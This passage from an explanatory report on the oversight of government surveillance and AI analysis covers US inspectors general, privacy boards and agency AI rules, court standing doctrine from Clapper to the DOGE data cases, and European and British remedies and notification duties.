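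The dismissals also matter in Europe. The EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which lets companies send Europeans' data to the United States, relied substantially on the board's independent reporting, as LeBlanc said in an interview that Just Security published.

### Inspectors general and privacy offices

Most US departments also have an inspector general, who audits the department from within and reports to both its head and Congress. Inspectors general usually have better access than any outside body and can publish embarrassing findings, but they can't order a programme to stop.

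In March 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general reported on 29 FBI applications for individual surveillance orders. The FBI could not produce the supporting files for four. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements, averaging about 20 each. The surveillance court had approved the applications without seeing the files. The FBI tightened its procedures in response to the findings. These applications were for targeted wiretaps, but an inspector could similarly check the reasons staff record for searching a database.

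The DHS inspector general's findings on purchased location data had a shorter-lived effect, since ICE's pause lasted less than two years. The independence of inspectors general has since become a problem too. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate those who had sued, partly because the president could give notice and dismiss them again.

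Departmental privacy offices are part of the departments whose programmes they check. DHS has had one by statute since 2002. The office reviews new systems and publishes assessments of their effect on privacy. It can catch a problem before officers start using a system, but its head works for the secretary who wants the system.

An agency can also withdraw its internal rules as easily as it adopted them. In September 2023 DHS issued a directive that barred officers from taking enforcement action based on a face match alone. The department reportedly withdrew it in early 2025, a few months before officers began using Mobile Fortify on the street. In March 2025 it also dismissed most of the staff of its civil rights office, which investigated complaints against the department.

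### Rules the agencies write for their own AI

The United States briefly had detailed rules for AI in national security. The framework issued with President Biden's October 2024 memorandum banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and labelled others "high-impact". Before using a high-impact system, an agency had to test it, assess its risks and make sure that trained people oversaw it. Agencies also had to keep an inventory of these systems.

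These rules bore more directly on AI surveillance than anything in the Privacy Act. Using a model to list likely protesters because of their opinions would have violated the first ban. The difficulty was enforcement, because an agency's own officials decided which uses were high-impact and could waive the safeguards, and the public saw little of the results. Just Security called the arrangement an important step but "almost entirely dependent on internal oversight".

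One argument for internal rules is that they can be more specific than a statute and can change as quickly as the technology does. An agency's engineers also understand its models better than a visiting inspector would. But a president can cancel such rules without a vote, as Trump did in June 2026. The rules' replacement, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, mostly restates duties that agencies already had. The details were due in September 2026, in a framework on governance and safeguards.

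Inspection is also less effective when the rules are weak. An inspector general who found a list of protesters in 2025 could have pointed to a specific ban. Under the June 2026 memorandum alone, the same inspector would have to argue that the list violated the Constitution or a statute, and the agency's lawyers would probably dispute that argument.

### How the bodies compare

| Body | Access to systems | Technical staff | Binding orders | Independence | Constraint? |
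|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Wide, by law | Yes, plus an outside panel | Not after an inspection, but can refuse warrants | Strong | Partly, over MI5's storage |
| Dutch CTIVD | Wide and direct | Yes | Yes, on complaints and under the temporary law | Strong | Yes, for five datasets |
| French CNCTR | Incomplete for hacked data | Yes | No, but can go to the Council of State | Strong | None known on algorithms |
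| Canadian review agency and its predecessor | Wide, except cabinet secrets | Some | No | Fairly strong | For about three years, through a court |
| European Data Protection Supervisor, over Europol | Wide | Yes | Yes | Strong | No, because the law changed |
| US privacy board | Wide | Some | No | Weak since January 2025 | Yes, on phone records |
| US inspectors general | Wide within their department | Varies | No | Weaker since January 2025 | Briefly, on location data |
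| DHS privacy office | Wide within the department | Some | Can hold up a new system | Weak | None known that lasted |

Binding orders helped in the Netherlands but not against Europol, and in both cases legislators later allowed longer storage. The phone records programme ended even though the American board had no power to issue orders. The board's 2014 report came 16 months before the law authorising the programme was due to expire, so Congress had the findings when it had to vote on the matter.

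The board's 2026 report on Section 702 was just as well timed, but the board had only one member, so opponents of the programme could dismiss the report as the view of a single presidential appointee.

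## Getting a court to hear the case

Inspectors can examine an agency's systems without waiting for a complaint, but most courts can't act until someone with standing sues. Standing is the right to bring a case, and it usually requires showing that the government's action has affected or will affect the person suing personally. Someone who wants to sue over secret surveillance must show, for example, that an agency read her messages, but the proof is in the agency's files, which it can refuse to disclose because they are secret.

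The cases below concern interception, storage and pooled records, and none depended on the use of AI. A person flagged by an AI model would have the same problem getting a court to hear a case.

### Clapper and the chain of guesses

When Congress passed Section 702 in 2008, a group of lawyers, journalists and human rights organisations sued at once. Their work involved calling and emailing people abroad whom the NSA might well target. One of the lawyers, Scott McKay, had defended a man acquitted of terrorism charges, and said the government had already intercepted 10,000 of that client's calls and 20,000 of his emails under earlier law.

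The Supreme Court refused to hear their arguments about the law, by five votes to four. Alito (2013), in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, held that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and listed five things the group could only guess at:

1. The government would target their foreign contacts.
2. It would use Section 702 rather than some other power.
3. The surveillance court would approve.
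4. The interception would succeed.
5. The group's own messages would be among those intercepted.

Some members of the group had paid to travel abroad and talk in person instead. Alito replied that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm they fear.

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought interception was very likely because the government had the motive, the equipment and a record of doing it. He seems to have been right about the likelihood. The second guess is harder to confirm, because even someone certain that the NSA had overheard her could rarely tell which law it had used.

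The group also warned that if it couldn't sue, nobody could. Alito thought this was no reason to find standing, and pointed to other ways the surveillance could be checked. The surveillance court reviews the programme, phone and internet companies can object to an order, and the government must notify anyone against whom it uses the evidence. But the Justice Department had not been notifying defendants properly, and it gave its first Section 702 notice in October 2013, eight months after the ruling. Agron Hasbajrami, the defendant in the New York case on warrants for queries, got his notice after he had pleaded guilty. His case shows that a notice can lead to a ruling on the merits, but only a handful of defendants have received a notice.

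### State secrets

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, came closer to overcoming this problem when it challenged Upstream, the part of Section 702 surveillance that takes messages from the internet's main cables. Its argument relied on how the technology works instead of guesses about the NSA's choices. Wikimedia argued that its traffic crosses every cable that carries internet data into and out of the United States, and that the NSA monitors at least one of them. It also argued that the NSA's software must copy everything on that cable, because it can't tell which messages involve a target until it has looked at them.

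An appeals court found Wikimedia's claim plausible in 2017 but dismissed eight other plaintiffs, who had argued only that the NSA's goals must lead it to collect nearly everything. The director of national intelligence then confirmed that the NSA was monitoring at least one such circuit. To dispute the copying, the government relied on an expert who had no classified knowledge of Upstream and who testified that the NSA could in theory filter out Wikimedia's traffic before the copying.

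In *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency* (Diaz, Motz and Rushing, 2021), the appeals court decided that the trial court had been wrong to reject the case for lack of standing. But two of the three judges ended the case because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The government had claimed the privilege over seven categories of information, including whom Upstream covers. The meaning of "international Internet link", a phrase in a declassified court opinion, was also classified.

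Judge Diana Gribbon Motz dissented on this point. According to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. court upholds dismissal of lawsuit against NSA on 'state secrets' grounds*, she thought the ruling stood for a "sweeping proposition" about when courts may dismiss such suits. She worried that the government could end a case by suggesting a far-fetched defence and then declaring the details secret.

Wikimedia had also argued that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act displaces the state secrets privilege by letting a judge examine surveillance records in private. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in March 2022 in *FBI v. Fazaga*, a case brought by three Muslim men in California who alleged that the FBI had sent an informant to record people at their mosques. The Court left open whether the privilege can end a whole lawsuit. The ACLU's *Wikimedia Foundation v National Security Agency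 Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* raised that question, but the Court declined to hear the case in February 2023.

The best argument for the privilege is that a ruling can itself reveal a secret. If a judge read the files privately and then ruled for Wikimedia, foreign intelligence services would learn something about which cables the NSA watches. A court could reduce that risk by wording its answers carefully, as a British tribunal does, but American courts normally explain their rulings in public.

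### How the data-sharing cases got in

The people who sued over pooled records in 2025 and 2026 had an easier start, because the government admitted that it was sharing the records. They still had to show that the sharing harmed someone.

An organisation can sue for its members if at least one of them could sue alone. In the case about the SAVE citizenship database, the League of Women Voters found four naturalised citizens whom Texas had asked to prove their citizenship after a SAVE check. Judge Sooknanan accepted this as an injury to voters, and she also found an injury to privacy. Under a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, an intangible harm must resemble one for which people could traditionally sue. She compared the data sharing to prying into someone's private affairs, breaking a confidence and defamation.

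Sauer, arguing for the government, replied that any harm came from Texas, because SAVE never reports to a state that someone is not a citizen, only that it cannot confirm the person's citizenship. States had made 59.7 million voter checks in 15 months, and the challengers had found four people affected. He also argued that passing a Social Security number from one agency to another injures nobody.

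The U.S. Supreme Court suspended Sooknanan's order but thought the League probably had standing, because one member in Louisiana had an out-of-date record and would probably have had to send in proof of citizenship. It did not decide whether the sharing was itself an injury. That question matters more for AI analysis, since most people in a pooled database will never receive a letter about it.

A federal appeals court covering Maryland, Virginia and nearby states had answered the question in April 2026, in the dispute over DOGE's access to Social Security files. In *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (Heytens, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), nine of the 15 judges held that unauthorised access to someone's personal information is an injury even if that person never finds out. Their example was a psychiatrist who hands a patient's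 private journal to the office janitor, who reads it. The patient is injured even though the psychiatrist and the janitor work in the same office.

Judge Julius Richardson disagreed, and five colleagues joined him. Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* reports his view that the traditional harm lies in knowing that someone is snooping on you in particular, whereas these employees had only "generalized access to a vast database". By that reasoning, adding more people to a database would never strengthen anyone's claim. The argument is reasonable if staff open a few files and ignore the rest, but weaker if an AI model processes every row. The government could still answer that no human had looked at the records.

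The challengers won on standing but lost their court order. Three of the nine judges joined Richardson's group in cancelling it. Those three reasoned that damages, or a later order to destroy the data, might repair the harm. After the judges heard the case, the government admitted that DOGE had shared Social Security data through an unauthorised outside server. It also said that team members might have agreed to give data to a group seeking to overturn election results. The three judges found this alarming but could consider only the evidence the trial judge had when she made her order.

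The ruling on standing has already helped another case. In July 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia refused to dismiss *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2026), a suit over access to federal personnel data. It did so after the government conceded that the appeals court had rejected its argument on standing.

### When damages are the only remedy

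The government's second objection is based on the Privacy Act itself. The Act lets a person ask a court to order an agency to show or correct a record. For other violations it offers only damages, and only if the agency acted intentionally or wilfully. Sauer argues that Congress chose these remedies deliberately, so nobody may use the general law on agency decisions to get a broader order. He adds that the Act lets only individuals sue, which would rule out the League.

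Two points favour the challengers. Sooknanan pointed out that in official guidance from 1975, when the Act was new, the government expected other kinds of court review to remain available. And when Congress extended some of the Act's rights to foreigners in 2016, it called those remedies "exclusive", a word it had not used for the original ones.

If the government wins this argument, many people will have no remedy. Stanmore Cooper, a pilot, had hidden his HIV infection from the aviation regulator, which discovered it after the Social Security Administration shared his benefit records with investigators. He sued for emotional distress, but in 2012 the Supreme Court held that the Privacy Act compensates only proven financial loss. Under that rule, someone whose medical history an agency unlawfully shared would receive no compensation unless they could prove it cost them money.

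### Challenging the law itself in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights also normally requires an applicant to be a victim, but since 1978 it has made an exception for secret surveillance. It set out the conditions in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* in December 2015. Zakharov, a publisher in St Petersburg, complained that Russian phone companies had to install equipment that gave the security service direct access to everyone's calls. He couldn't prove that anyone had listened to his own calls.

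The court first asks whether the law could affect the applicant, either because she belongs to a group it targets or because it covers all users of a service. It then asks whether her own country offers an effective way to complain. If it doesn't, she can challenge the law simply because it exists. If it does, she must show that something about her situation puts her at risk of surveillance. Zakharov had no effective remedy at home, since Russian courts expected proof of interception and nobody had to tell him about it, and the court ruled unanimously in his favor.

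In *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland*, decided in May 2024, a lawyer and four activists used the same route. The court found that Poland had violated their right to private life through its rules on covert surveillance, its storage of everyone's communications data and its anti-terrorism law. Under the American test in *Clapper*, a court would probably have refused to hear their case because they could only guess that the government had targeted them.

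One objection to this approach is that judges have to assess a law in the abstract, without evidence of how officials use it. Another is that a winning applicant still doesn't learn whether anyone watched her. The cases are also slow; Zakharov waited about nine years. His victory didn't constrain Russia, which in 2016 passed a law requiring companies to store the content of messages for up to six months.

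### A tribunal that doesn't ask for proof

In Britain, anyone who suspects covert surveillance can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal for free, without first proving it happened. The tribunal can demand the agencies' files and read them in private. So that the legal questions can be argued in public, it assumes that the alleged surveillance happened and asks whether that would be lawful. The tribunal has ruled against MI5 over its storage of data.

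Most complaints fail. In 2015 the tribunal upheld 8 of the 219 complaints it decided, or about 4%, and in 2016 it upheld about 7%. It dismissed roughly half as frivolous or vexatious. Many other complainants received "no determination", which means either that nobody had watched them or that the surveillance was lawful. The low success rate is therefore poor evidence of how often agencies break the law.

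Amnesty International's American branch lost *Clapper* because it could only speculate that its communications were being intercepted. In 2015 the British tribunal told Amnesty's London-based organisation that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had intercepted its emails and kept them longer than its own rules allowed, and ordered GCHQ to destroy them. Hundreds of people then asked whether GCHQ held their data too. In 2016 the tribunal ruled that suspicion alone wasn't enough, and that each person had to explain why their situation put them at risk of surveillance.

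### The American court for Europeans

The United States has created a similar body, but Americans at home can't use it. President Biden set up the Data Protection Review Court in October 2022 so that the EU would allow companies to send Europeans' data to the United States again. A European complains to her national data protection regulator, which forwards the complaint, and a civil liberties officer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence investigates it. The complainant can then ask for a review by three judges, and a security-cleared lawyer is appointed to present her side.

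The complainant does not have to show that anyone collected her data. Whatever the judges find, they tell her only that they either found no violation or ordered a remedy. Their orders bind the agencies and can require them to delete data.

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the data deal, arguing that a US court created by the executive was not independent. The EU's General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. It noted that the attorney general can remove the US court's judges only for cause and that intelligence agencies may not interfere with their work. It also held that bulk collection does not need prior authorisation if the US court can review it afterwards. The General Court judged the deal as it stood in July 2023, so it did not weigh the January 2025 dismissals from the US privacy board, which advises on choosing the judges and reviews how the complaints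 system works.

Latombe appealed in October 2025 to the EU's Court of Justice, which considers only points of law. Law360's *Top Privacy And AI Developments Of 2026* (2026) also reports that a US Supreme Court decision has raised questions about the deal's future. This is probably *Trump v. Slaughter*, the ruling on dismissals from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the deal against companies. The review court's judges have even weaker protection from dismissal, because it rests on an executive order and a regulation that a president can revoke.

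The court's decisions are classified and none is publicly known, so outsiders have no record by which to judge it. When the European Commission reviewed the system in 2024, nobody had yet submitted a complaint.

| Forum | What the person must show | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | An actual or imminent injury from the programme she challenges | A public ruling, unless state secrets end the case |
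| European Court of Human Rights | That the law could affect her, plus personal risk if her country offers an effective remedy | Whether the law is adequate |
| UK tribunal | A suspicion with some basis | Whether she won, but not why if she lost |
| US review court for Europeans | Nothing about collection | The same answer in every case |

### Telling people afterwards

A duty to notify people once surveillance ends would remove much of the difficulty. If the NSA told the Ohio woman with the cousin in Istanbul that it had stored her emails under Section 702, she would no longer have to guess about any of Alito's five points. The government could also hardly claim that the surveillance was secret, though it could still protect its methods.

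After an ordinary American wiretap, the court must generally ensure that the person named in the order is told within 90 days of the order's end, although a judge can allow a delay. Notification is harder in intelligence work because an operation may never clearly finish. German agencies must tell people after intercepting their communications unless this would endanger the purpose of the interception. An independent commission must approve long delays, and after five years it can permanently excuse the agency from telling them. Sweden required its signals intelligence agency to notify people when it had used search terms directly linked to them, but by the time of the 2021 European Court of Human Rights ruling, the agency had never done so, citing secrecy.

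In that ruling, the judges also questioned how much notification adds when states intercept communications in bulk. They thought a tribunal open to anyone who suspects surveillance might protect people better than notices that agencies can delay. But such a tribunal helps only people who complain, and people with no reason to suspect surveillance won't.

Automated analysis also raises the question of whom to notify. In its 2020 ruling on French traffic scanning, the EU's Court of Justice required authorities to notify a person individually if the software flags her and they identify her to investigate further, as soon as doing so would no longer jeopardise their work. In the earlier example of 10 million files, the model wrongly flagged 999,000 people. If an agency identified and investigated all of them, it would eventually have to notify each one. It could avoid most of these notices by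 leaving most of the flags unchecked, since people whom the software has scored but nobody has investigated would have no right to individual notice.
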